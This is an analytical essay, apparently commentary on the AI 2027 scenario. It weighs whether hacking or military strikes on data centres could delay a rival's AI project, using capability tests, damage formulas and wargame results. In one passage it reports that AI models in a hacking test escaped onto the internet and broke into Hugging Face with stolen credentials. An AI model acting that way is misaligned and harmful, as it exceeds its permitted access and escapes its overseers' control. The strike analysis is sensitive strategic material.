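Dean's horizons become less certain as they get longer. His early estimates come from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, the hardest of which took the fastest human team 25 hours. He assumes that real hacking is about five times harder than a competition, so an AI that solved every problem would have a horizon of about 5 hours. OpenBrain reaches that in December 2026. After that, there is no test to extrapolate from, and Dean assumes that hacking ability keeps growing along with the progress multiplier. Between August and December 2027, OpenBrain's horizon grows 500-fold, doubling about every two weeks.

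### The gap in 2026

Measured progress is much slower than that. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a hacking task can be, in expert working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this limit was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, as of February 2026 the limit for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

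China's position is harder to measure, but many of its companies publish their model weights, so outsiders can test the models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examines GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, the gap was mostly 6 to 10 months.

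A lag in months can be turned into a ratio of horizons. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, a model that is $L$ months ahead has a horizon $2^{L/d}$ times as long:

$$2^{4/4.7} \approx 1.8 \qquad\qquad 2^{7/4.7} \approx 2.8$$

The best American models would then have about two or three times the hacking horizon of the best Chinese open-weight ones. Dean's April 2025 forecast of a 2.5-fold ratio for December 2026 has held up well. He expected American sabotage to slow China by only 2% at that ratio, or about a week per year. At this rate of progress, the United States would need a lead of about 21 months to reach the 23-fold advantage from the poll.

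Later tests of Chinese models suggest a similar gap. The American standards agency NIST estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the same model six to seven months behind on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several cyber tests. With a 4.7-month doubling time, those lags again give ratios between 1.8 and 2.8.

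A single estimate of the gap in months leaves out how much it varies by task, though. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, with the strongest American models. (CAISI is NIST's centre for testing AI.) One task was to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control, the most serious result, in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

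The gap looks very small in other tests. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test in which two Chinese models matched or beat five from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws at 81 cents each, while the cheapest American model cost $9.54 per flaw. The security firm A Security ran the test on its own hacking system and included no Anthropic models, so the results don't show that China has caught up with the best American models.

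The results probably differ because the tests vary in difficulty. Web applications with planted flaws are fairly easy targets, and weaker models can do well on them. A hardened AI project is a difficult target, so the Kimi K3 results seem more relevant to sabotage. Long attacks also matter more than short ones, and AISI found a wider gap on long attacks, although from fewer tests. A possible reason, suggested by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, is that open-weight models can look very strong but sometimes lack the more general ability of the leading closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, offers some evidence that China is catching up even on long attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on the firm's hardest scenarios. Closed models began to solve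 some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by July.

Price also matters, because Dean's definition of the hacking horizon requires an AI to do the work for no more than humans would cost. In AISI's tests, a task that cost $15 with Opus 4.6 cost about $6 with GLM-5.2. A country with cheaper models can run more copies for the same money, which might partly make up for the models being weaker, at least in attacks that involve many separate attempts.

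### How far the calculation can be trusted

The ratio of two or three could be wrong in several ways, and the most serious errors would make it too low. A lag between release dates compares a new Chinese model with an American one that is already out of date. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already appeared, and both had beaten AISI's 4.7-month trend by a wide margin. AISI can't measure that margin exactly because the longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the Chinese model had about the same cyber ability as Opus 4.6, but on the test with browser flaws GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

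The tests also compare models that outsiders can access, while a government would use its best. China may have stronger models that it hasn't released. American companies certainly withhold some of theirs, which might widen the gap if Chinese models gained their hacking skills partly by copying, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests.

AISI and Dean also measure slightly different things. AISI's horizon is for one expert and an 80% success rate, while Dean's is for a team of five and a 50% success rate. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task. The ratio between two countries' horizons should depend less on these choices than the horizons themselves do, but nobody has checked.

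None of this easily raises the ratio to 23. With a seven-month lag, the hacking horizon would have to double about every six and a half weeks, three times as fast as AISI's trend. With a four-month lag, it would have to double every four weeks. The two newest models in AISI's analysis might be the start of a faster trend, but the institute says it can't tell yet.

In *AI 2027* the advantage comes from fast progress rather than a long lead. When OpenBrain's horizon doubles every two weeks, a lead of two and a half months is enough for a 50-fold advantage. The 40% slowdown therefore depends on the scenario's claim that AI will make AI research hundreds of times faster by the end of 2027. If the acceleration is slower, the slowdown from sabotage should stay close to the 2% or 3% in the earlier columns of Dean's table.

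### Whether AI helps defenders as much

An AI that can find security flaws in a rival's systems can also find them in its owner's. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to discover flaws. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, repeats the usual reply that defenders have to fix everything because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

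That reply applies better to theft than to sabotage. A thief only has to get the weights out once, but a saboteur who wants to keep a rival 40% slower for months has to keep getting in, because after each attack the victim can find the fault, close the hole and go back to an earlier copy. The advice in *Red Kraken* for American transport systems would also help an AI company, which could keep backups that nobody can alter and practise restoring earlier versions of its models.

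The published tests can't establish how such a contest would go, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The attacker also starts with access to the network, which an air gap is meant to prevent. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

AI has broken into at least one real company. According to CSIS, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models in a test of their hacking ability had gotten onto the internet and into Hugging Face, an online community for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. This is more worrying than any result on a simulated network, but a service that millions of people reach over the internet is much easier to attack than an isolated compound at Tianwan.

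A lead in AI also protects the country that has it. An American company can spend several months using its best model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities before a Chinese model of the same strength appears. AISI also describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and warns that it is short. In Dean's forecast, Chinese hackers never slow OpenBrain by more than 5% because their AI is so much weaker, even though OpenBrain's data centres are scattered and its security is worse than DeepCent's for most of 2027.

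By contrast, DeepCent's defenders in December rely on an AI with a fiftieth of the attacker's hacking horizon, and even an air gap no longer prevents a 40% slowdown. Dean tentatively predicts that during 2028 both sides will approach a limit at which defence has the advantage, as their AIs get better at designing protections and fixing bugs. If he is right, 40% is close to the peak, and the United States would have only a short time in which hacking could seriously delay China. Some people at OpenBrain doubt that hacking would be enough even before then. In October 2027, the researchers and executives who oppose a pause assume that sabotaging the Chinese project would probably require kinetic strikes.

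## Physical attacks on data centres

In AI 2027, China's data centre at Tianwan has an air gap that keeps hackers out but wouldn't stop a missile. After months of hacking achieve little, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. In the October 2027 debate over Agent-4, strikes are still considered an extreme and unlikely option. Under simple assumptions, destroying half of a country's AI chips would set it back about six months. The country could shorten that delay in several ways, but a war that cut off Taiwan's chip factories could make it several times longer.

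### What becomes of the Pentagon's plan

In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a model whose reasoning people can read, but the new model speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. Hacking can't restore the American lead, because both sides now have very tight security. American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about a quarter, and OpenBrain's precautions slow its work too.

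The President concentrates American computing power in OpenBrain rather than bombing the Chinese zone, although this would be a natural time to attack. In November he uses the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

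China now has the stronger reason to attack. AIs do all the research, so Chinese researchers can no longer make up for the country's shortage of chips, and China's leaders fear that the American lead will become too large to close. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but the two governments reach no agreement. In February 2028 OpenBrain's newest model warns the President that an all-out race could lead to war, possibly nuclear war. He chooses to race anyway, hoping that China won't fight or that the two sides can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

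In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, it has superintelligence by April, and neither country has bombed the other's data centres by then. In the ending where it never slows down, both countries build up huge arsenals, which the notes suggest might include small drones for attacking data centres. The two countries agree to end the build-up in 2029, without having fought.

China's restraint in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is hard to believe. Its leaders expect to lose permanently, have threatened war, and were already preparing to invade Taiwan. Fear of the American response or doubts about how much damage they could do might hold them back.

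### Which side would strike first

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly to explain why the trailing side might attack. A country without nuclear weapons that hears its rival will have them next year can either surrender or try something desperate to destroy the rival's programme. He writes that if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider strikes on American data centres. The same fear could push the two countries towards a deal, though Alexander leaves readers to decide how likely that is.

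In his account, the leading country is also dangerous, but mostly after it gets superintelligence. It then has a strong incentive to use the technology before its rival catches up, perhaps to change the rival's government without bloodshed. The trailing country has to act before that point, but the leading country doesn't need to bomb anything by then unless its lead is very thin or it wants time to check that its AI is safe.

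Clark takes the opposite view in *Import AI 430*, concluding that a country in the lead is more likely to attack. He quotes a RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, on when a country is most likely to attack to stop a rival from gaining the upper hand. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. But leaders of a trailing country could hold these beliefs just as firmly, and a country that expects to come second seems to have the most reason to fear a lasting first-mover advantage.

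*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay based on a computer model of strikes, argues that China would attack only if three things were true. It would have to be obvious to Beijing, for example from its spies, that the United States was about to reach superintelligence. Beijing would also have to believe that the United States could and would use it to strip China of its power, and that the risk of a world war was low enough to accept.

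Even then, the essay describes a Chinese first strike as "almost infeasible", although China has more reason than the United States to strike first. China would have to hit many more targets than the United States would, with armed forces that are much less able to fight far from home. China also depends on imported Nvidia chips, so an attack on America's chip supply would damage its own supply. If the United States retaliated in proportion, China would end up further behind than it began.

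### An American proposal

Policy advisers have started to discuss strikes too. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI is close or already exists, without forecasting whether it will arrive. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former Obama White House official. The report considers the choices in four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, or both do.

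Stokes suggests that Washington consider strikes if China reaches AGI first or is about to, perhaps through a "surprise technological breakthrough". Strikes come last on his list of options. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while kinetic attacks would be the most dangerous option, carry the most risk of escalation and could start a general war.

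CNAS recommends that the US government prepare by using a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might try to block a Chinese AGI project. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes also wants agencies such as the Department of Defense to assess what intelligence would justify such measures. CNAS also recommends better ways to track progress towards AGI, a diplomatic channel with China, and plans to steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

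Several of CNAS's own findings weaken the case for bombing. The report argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If that took years, the United States would have time to copy or steal the technology. CNAS also warns that AGI might arrive gradually, with no moment outsiders could observe. Washington would then have no clear signal for an attack, and might strike too early on poor evidence, or so late that China had already copied the system to other sites. AGI also isn't yet the main goal of China's AI community, so Washington might bomb a project pursuing something else.

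The proposal drew angry replies. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compares talk of using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and accuses CNAS of keeping the most dangerous option politically open. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future. Futurism objected that AGI "remains a fantasy", according to Azernews.

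Futurism's objection doesn't quite answer CNAS's argument, which is only about what governments should do if AGI does come. Planning for an unlikely event can be sensible, and officials who have never examined the option might be more likely to choose it in a panic. But Global Times has a fair point that plans can make an option seem normal. TechRadar's objection is the hardest to answer. If the United States may bomb a Chinese project because AGI would be dangerous in Chinese hands, China could use the same reasoning against American projects, and could do so first because American companies are ahead.

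### Months lost for each chip destroyed

Suppose that AI progress is proportional to computing power. If a strike destroys a share $f$ of a country's AI chips, and the country needs $R$ months to replace them, it works at $1-f$ of its normal speed for those months. The progress it loses, in months, is

$$f \times R$$

If AI progress is proportional to computing power, losing half its chips for twelve months delays a country by six months. In *AI 2027*, the zone at Tianwan holds 60% of China's AI computing power in August 2027. Destroying it would set China back a little over seven months if replacement took a year, compared with the lead of about a month that the United States gains by hacking.

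How long it would take to replace a destroyed data centre is very uncertain. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) attributes slow construction in the United States to transformer shortages, permit delays and crowded electricity grids, and reports that China plans more than 300 new data centres for both commercial and military use. The United States might therefore take longer to rebuild than China. But a government in an emergency could waive permits and take scarce equipment from other customers. The notes to *AI 2027* cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, but treat the figure with great suspicion.

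Chips may be harder to replace than buildings. Taiwan fabricates and packages most of the world's AI chips, and according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. If a strike led to a war that cut off Taiwan, $R$ might be 36 months instead of twelve, and losing half the chips would cause an 18-month delay. But an attack can disable a data centre without destroying its chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that a large cluster goes offline if its power or cooling fails. The owner could then repair the site or move the chips, and might lose much less time.

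The simple formula probably also overstates the loss because it assumes that all the replacements arrive on the last day. If they arrive at a steady rate over the twelve months, the average loss is half as large, and the country loses three months.

Progress may also slow by a smaller proportion than computing power falls, because researchers run their most useful experiments first. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, for example, a country that loses half its chips still works at 71% of its old speed and loses about three and a half months of progress per year. Under the same assumption, each chip lost slows progress more than the one before, and a country that loses 90% of its chips works at 32% of its old speed and loses about eight months per year.

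Companies could also offset some of the loss by switching chips from serving customers to research. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* assumes that the leading company initially uses 37% of its best computing power to serve customers and the other 63% for research. If it lost half of the total and used everything left for research, research would have 50% of the original total instead of 63%. Research would slow by only a fifth, causing a delay of about two and a half months, but the company would have to stop serving its customers. This reserve may not last, because the customers' share later falls to about 9% in the model, which would put the delay back up to more than five months.

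| Half the chips destroyed, and... | Months lost |
|---|---|
| All replacements arrive after 12 months | 6 |
| Replacements arrive steadily over 12 months | 3 |
| Speed rises with the square root of computing power | 3.5 |
| The company moves its customers' 37% to research | 2.5 |
| All replacements arrive after 36 months | 18 |

Each row changes one assumption, but a real victim could combine them.

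An attacker might not destroy half the chips. If a country spread them evenly over 40 sites and the attacker destroyed ten, the country would lose a quarter of its chips, or three months of progress. By contrast, one successful attack on Tianwan would remove most of China's computing power.

A strike also can't undo research that the victim has already done. The algorithmic secrets are in people's heads as well as on computers, and copies of the weights may survive elsewhere. If they do, the victim loses only the unsaved part of a training run and continues more slowly from the last save. Tight security could increase the damage, because a project that keeps its weights in a single guarded place to prevent theft might lose them all in one attack.

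Seizing other companies' chips could help the victim of an attack most. In *AI 2027*, the President can combine half of the world's AI computing power, including the 20% of the world total that OpenBrain already has. If an attacker destroyed all of OpenBrain's chips, the President could still give it the other 30%, one and a half times what it had before. The attacker would have to destroy more than three-fifths of the combined total to leave OpenBrain with less than its original share. China has no such reserve in the scenario because it has already merged its main projects. The real China apparently hadn't done so by August 2026, so it could still respond to a strike in this way.

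### A model of longer campaigns

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* examines these responses together. It forecasts how many chips each country will have and uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to estimate when each would reach superintelligence. It then simulates destroying some of those chips and measures the delay.

A single attack on 50 to 90% of a country's existing computing power has very little effect on the date, because each year brings more new computing power than the last. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a country's computing power doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but spares the factories:

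| Computing power (before the attack = 1) | Just after | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| With an attack | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Share of what it would have had | 10% | 55% | 78% | 89% |

After a year the country has slightly more computing power than it had before the attack.

In the model, the largest delay from destroying the handful of plants that make or package the most advanced chips is nearly ten times as long as from hitting data centres alone. But the attacker has to destroy them before the rival has installed most of the chips it needs, when governments still have little evidence that superintelligence is coming. Attacking factories and data centres together remains useful for longer. The attacker gains the most time by continuing to destroy 90% of new computing power every month, which would mean fighting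 a long war.

The overall estimate is a delay of one to five years. No attack made in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. Even the combined attack on factories and data centres lost nearly all its effect if the victim's government gave 90% of the surviving computing power to its leading company. After a weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, that reallocation could leave the company with more computing power than it would have had without the attack, which would speed up the project the attacker meant to stop.

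These results depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about fast software progress, so they don't independently confirm *AI 2027*. If AI speeds up research less than the project expects, chips will matter for longer and strikes could gain more time. The model also assumes that the victim keeps building on schedule. The author concedes that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for new data centres after an attack, so a government would probably have to fund them.

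A country might attack a rival's data centres to gain time for safety research, but any time it gained might be of little use. One essay argues that the victim would respond by moving its work into hardened sites under military control and looking for AI capabilities that could defeat the new threat. The two governments would also trust each other less, which would make it harder to negotiate a slowdown.

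### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. TechRadar says the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline, and calls such strikes "fairly effective" against AI systems. But it gives no figure for how long the outage lasted or how much equipment Amazon had to replace, so its account doesn't show whether $R$ is closer to one month or twelve.

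The length of a cloud company's outage is also a poor measure of the harm to an AI project. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that data can move between sites fairly easily. A damaged data centre's customers might therefore be working again within days if their provider had room elsewhere. A company training a leading AI model can move its weights just as easily, but it needs a huge number of free chips to resume training, so its work could be stopped for longer.

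The political situation was also different. Iran was already in conflict with the United States, had no nuclear weapons, and hit commercial buildings in other countries. An attack on Tianwan would hit the mainland of a nuclear power and might start a war. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres are within their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. The Gulf attacks are therefore weak evidence that either country would bomb the other's AI project.

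CSIS wants Washington to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, without specifying which companies it means. Technology companies have no air defences of their own, but such a threat might protect their sites abroad. It would add little for sites on American soil, where an attack would already be an attack on the United States.

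In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centres for the most advanced AI. If American companies come to rely on those sites, an enemy could destroy a large share of their computing power without attacking American territory, and might expect a milder response than if it bombed the mainland.

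## What players did when they could attack a rival's AI project

Estimates of lost computing power can show what an attack on data centres might gain, but not whether a leader would order one. That depends on how frightened leaders are and how they expect the other side to react. Several groups have studied this by having people play the leaders. Their players steal from rival AI projects very often, and a side that is losing the race sometimes attacks near the end. The designers mostly describe these choices with words like "often" and "several" instead of counting them, so it's hard to tell how common they are.

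### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the longest record of these games. It began as free-form role-play in 2017 and became a structured game at a workshop in Oxford in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that three of the game's designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

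A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. The teams race towards "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Each turn represents two years. A team gets two policy actions per turn, which can be almost anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among projects on a map of possible technologies. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then works out the results of all the actions together. Each team has a budget and scores for its military strength, hacking ability and influence. Whether an attack succeeds depends on these scores, the facilitator's judgement and often a roll of the dice.

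Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Governments spied more than companies did, mostly by hacking, though a Chinese team might also bribe Chinese employees of Western firms. Victims often did not know about the theft until the last turns, when they realised they might have lost their whole lead because of poor security.

Late in games of Intelligence Rising, one bloc surprisingly often had the best hackers while the other had the best AI. This couldn't easily happen in *AI 2027*, where each side's hacking ability comes from its AI and the United States leads in both. In Intelligence Rising, a team can build up its hacking score in other ways. For example, China might gain a decisive advantage in hacking by nationalising Baidu. The side that is behind in AI therefore has a better chance of a successful attack than China's DeepCent ever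 does in *AI 2027*. If *AI 2027* is right about where hacking ability will come from, the game makes theft and sabotage look too easy for the trailing side.

### Attacks by the losing side

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government working with its own country's companies, and both American and Chinese blocs launched such attacks. In a typical case, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is close to success and launch a joint cyberattack to halt the work or steal the result. Some teams escalated to troops or autonomous weapons, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the same pattern and adds that the designers have become more worried about it over time.

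Attackers had two main motives. Most feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on everyone, so they attacked even when the leader had worked hard to make its AI safe. Others attacked because the leader was careless about safety. For example, a Chinese team might order a physical attack because two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Better safety testing might have prevented these attacks, but it would not have reassured a government that feared American dominance.

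Before the final turns, players who used military force mostly used it around Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded to take over the factories of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, mainly because of computing power. The invasion set the American companies back significantly, and sometimes helped China if it could restart the factories. Losing the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. The facilitators thought the real setback might be worse, because their games assumed that TSMC's new plant in Arizona would open in 2026 or 2027, and in 2024 they expected it to open in 2028.

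War never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, reduced the number of researchers, caused safety research to be lost and gave everyone a reason to deploy their AI in a hurry. The facilitators decided how much damage a war did, so this result partly reflects their beliefs. Players seemed to find hacking more acceptable than military force, but the facilitators found that building up hacking ability could destabilise a game more than building up armed forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

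Agreements to slow down or develop the AI jointly were rare, and players often broke them. In some games, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it was complying, and usually at least one wasn't. That sounds worse than it is. If each of four teams independently keeps its word 80% of the time, the chance that at least one cheats is

$$1-0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

An agreement among four parties can fail more than half the time even when each party is fairly trustworthy. Much the same would be true of a real agreement between two governments and the companies they have to supervise.

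The two-year turns also affect the results. The crisis in *AI 2027*, from the theft of Agent-2 to the argument over Agent-4, would fit inside one turn. The game treats a two-month lead the same as a twenty-month lead, which may be why several teams often reached radically transformative AI together on the final turn. Long turns also put pressure on a losing team to attack early, because a team that lets a turn pass may not get another chance, whereas a real government could watch its rival for another month.

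### How the facilitators changed their minds

Running the games made the three facilitators much more worried that fears about AI could cause a direct military conflict. They think the runner-up will probably feel justified in attacking, because without a prior treaty it has no assurance that its political system will survive if the other side succeeds. They also came to see stolen AI as one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in a race.

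They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western countries, although all three live in Britain or the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values. They now think a good outcome often requires each country to give the other such guarantees, but they don't know how anyone would enforce them. The winner could break its promise once it had the AI, unless both countries had built restrictions into their systems beforehand and let each other inspect their most secret projects.

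The facilitators also noticed that no team delayed deploying its AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though almost every game explicitly offered this choice and many of the players knew a lot about AI safety. This weakens the argument that a country could sabotage its rival to gain time for safety work, since the players who had time didn't use it that way. Some teams agreed to pause earlier, before the most advanced AI was within reach, and those games tended to end better. The facilitators suspect that such caution may be less realistic.

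It's hard to know how much the games changed the facilitators' minds. Between 2020 and 2024 they also saw the release of ChatGPT and several years of faster AI progress than they had expected. They had deliberately made technology in the game advance faster than their median estimates, then found that the real world was keeping up with it. That might have made them more worried even if they had never run a game.

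### The president's advisers

RAND's simulated cabinet meetings show how discussion within one government might lead it to attack or to decide against attacking. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, staff papers set out possible responses, and the players recommend what the president should do. Nobody plays China, so no opponent can deter them or retaliate. RAND has used the same format for other crises, such as the one in *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues.

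*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which no attack has yet occurred. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claims that it has already built AGI and asks the government for help.

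Many suggestions had nothing to do with slowing China down. Players often wanted to invest in American companies and relax energy regulations, and some proposed giving AI developers access to secret government data. Players also doubted the technical claims they had heard. They wanted the government to be able to check for itself whether China's timetable was realistic, whether the company had AGI, and whether developing AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

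Players who believed in a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice, which the government could have followed only by bypassing its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but might provoke a crisis with China. Other players worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind, and would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

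A simple calculation shows why the belief matters so much. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival will gain a lasting advantage if nobody interferes, $s$ the share of that chance that an attack removes, $L$ the loss if the rival does gain the advantage, and $C$ the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

$$p \times s \times L > C$$

Suppose the loss would be ten times as bad as the harm from attacking, and an attack would cut the danger by a quarter. Attacking is then worthwhile only if $p$ is above 40%. An adviser who puts $p$ at 60% should recommend attacking, and one who puts it at 20% should oppose it, even if they agree about everything else.

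But the exercise doesn't prove that the belief caused the advice. Someone who already favoured a hard line against China might believe in a first-mover advantage because it supports that position. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that intelligence agencies expect the advantage to last, and the other half that the agencies expect it to fade. "Aggressive" also covers responses other than sabotage, such as tighter export controls to counter China's progress.

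### Cyber Surprise

Sabotage came up much more directly in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials. In the exercise, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI called LING MAO that can analyse, write and repair software. American agencies start to lose access to Chinese networks they have been able to enter for years, because the AI is fixing the networks' weaknesses at unprecedented speed.

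Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telephone networks. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacker might be a third party or an AI that its operators no longer control.

Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO, the Chinese model, or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before losing it. Others suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. These players feared a lasting change in the balance of power and thought this could justify risking retaliation, although they knew little about what LING MAO could do or how close American models were to matching it. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* calls this a "striking willingness to escalate". The phrase comes from a summary for general readers and may be stronger than RAND's own conclusion.

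The way RAND wrote the scenario explains much of the players' haste. If the United States loses half of its remaining access each week, waiting two weeks for better evidence leaves it with a quarter. That loss would matter even to a cautious adviser. Such a rapid decline is plausible, since AI helps defenders too. But the same people might have waited if the access had lasted for a year.

Sabotage and theft also conflict, at least when both depend on the same hidden access. Sabotage eventually makes the owner look for intruders, which puts a spy who is still copying a model at risk of discovery. The United States might have had to choose between sabotage and theft.

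In another RAND exercise, China attacks AI sites in the United States. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. China first runs a propaganda campaign that exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide on a response in time and worried that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures would be too weak. RAND scripted the Chinese attacks, so the games aren't evidence of how likely China is to carry them out.

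### Beliefs about timing

RAND has also built games about how governments compete over AGI. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one about how AGI would change relations between countries. A later game, Breakwater, deals specifically with attacks on a rival's AI industry. According to *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Breakwater's designers want to know when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how players' beliefs about the date of AGI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents what it has learned from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

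Expecting AGI soon could make a player more or less likely to attack. The player is more afraid of losing, which raises $p$ in the calculation above, but a late attack may achieve less, which lowers $s$. The computer model of strikes in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, for example, favoured early attacks on chip factories.

Suppose again that the loss would be ten times as bad as the cost of attacking, so that $p \times s$ has to exceed 0.1:

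| | Rival's AGI is years away | Rival's AGI is months away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lasting advantage for the rival, $p$ | 30% | 60% |
| Share of the danger that an attack removes, $s$ | 40% | 10% |
| $p \times s$ | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Is an attack worthwhile? | Yes, just | No |

With these made-up numbers, the best time to attack is when leaders feel least urgency. If players in Breakwater mostly attack at the last moment, they may be panicking, or they may think late attacks work better than they do in the computer model. The game's designers could help separate these explanations by asking players for their estimates before each move.

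### Players with nothing to lose

Real leaders would presumably be more careful than the players in these games, none of whom risked a real city, army or career. A president who bombs a data centre in China might start a war that kills millions of people. Players had even less reason for caution at the end of *Intelligence Rising*, where some conflicts broke out in the closing minutes and teams had no future turns in which to suffer for their choices.

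The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same weakness. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. The RAND model *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that cooperation becomes possible when the players also consider shared dangers that build up over time, such as AI escaping control. A game that stops when someone gets the AI ends before most of those dangers can occur, so the players have to imagine them.

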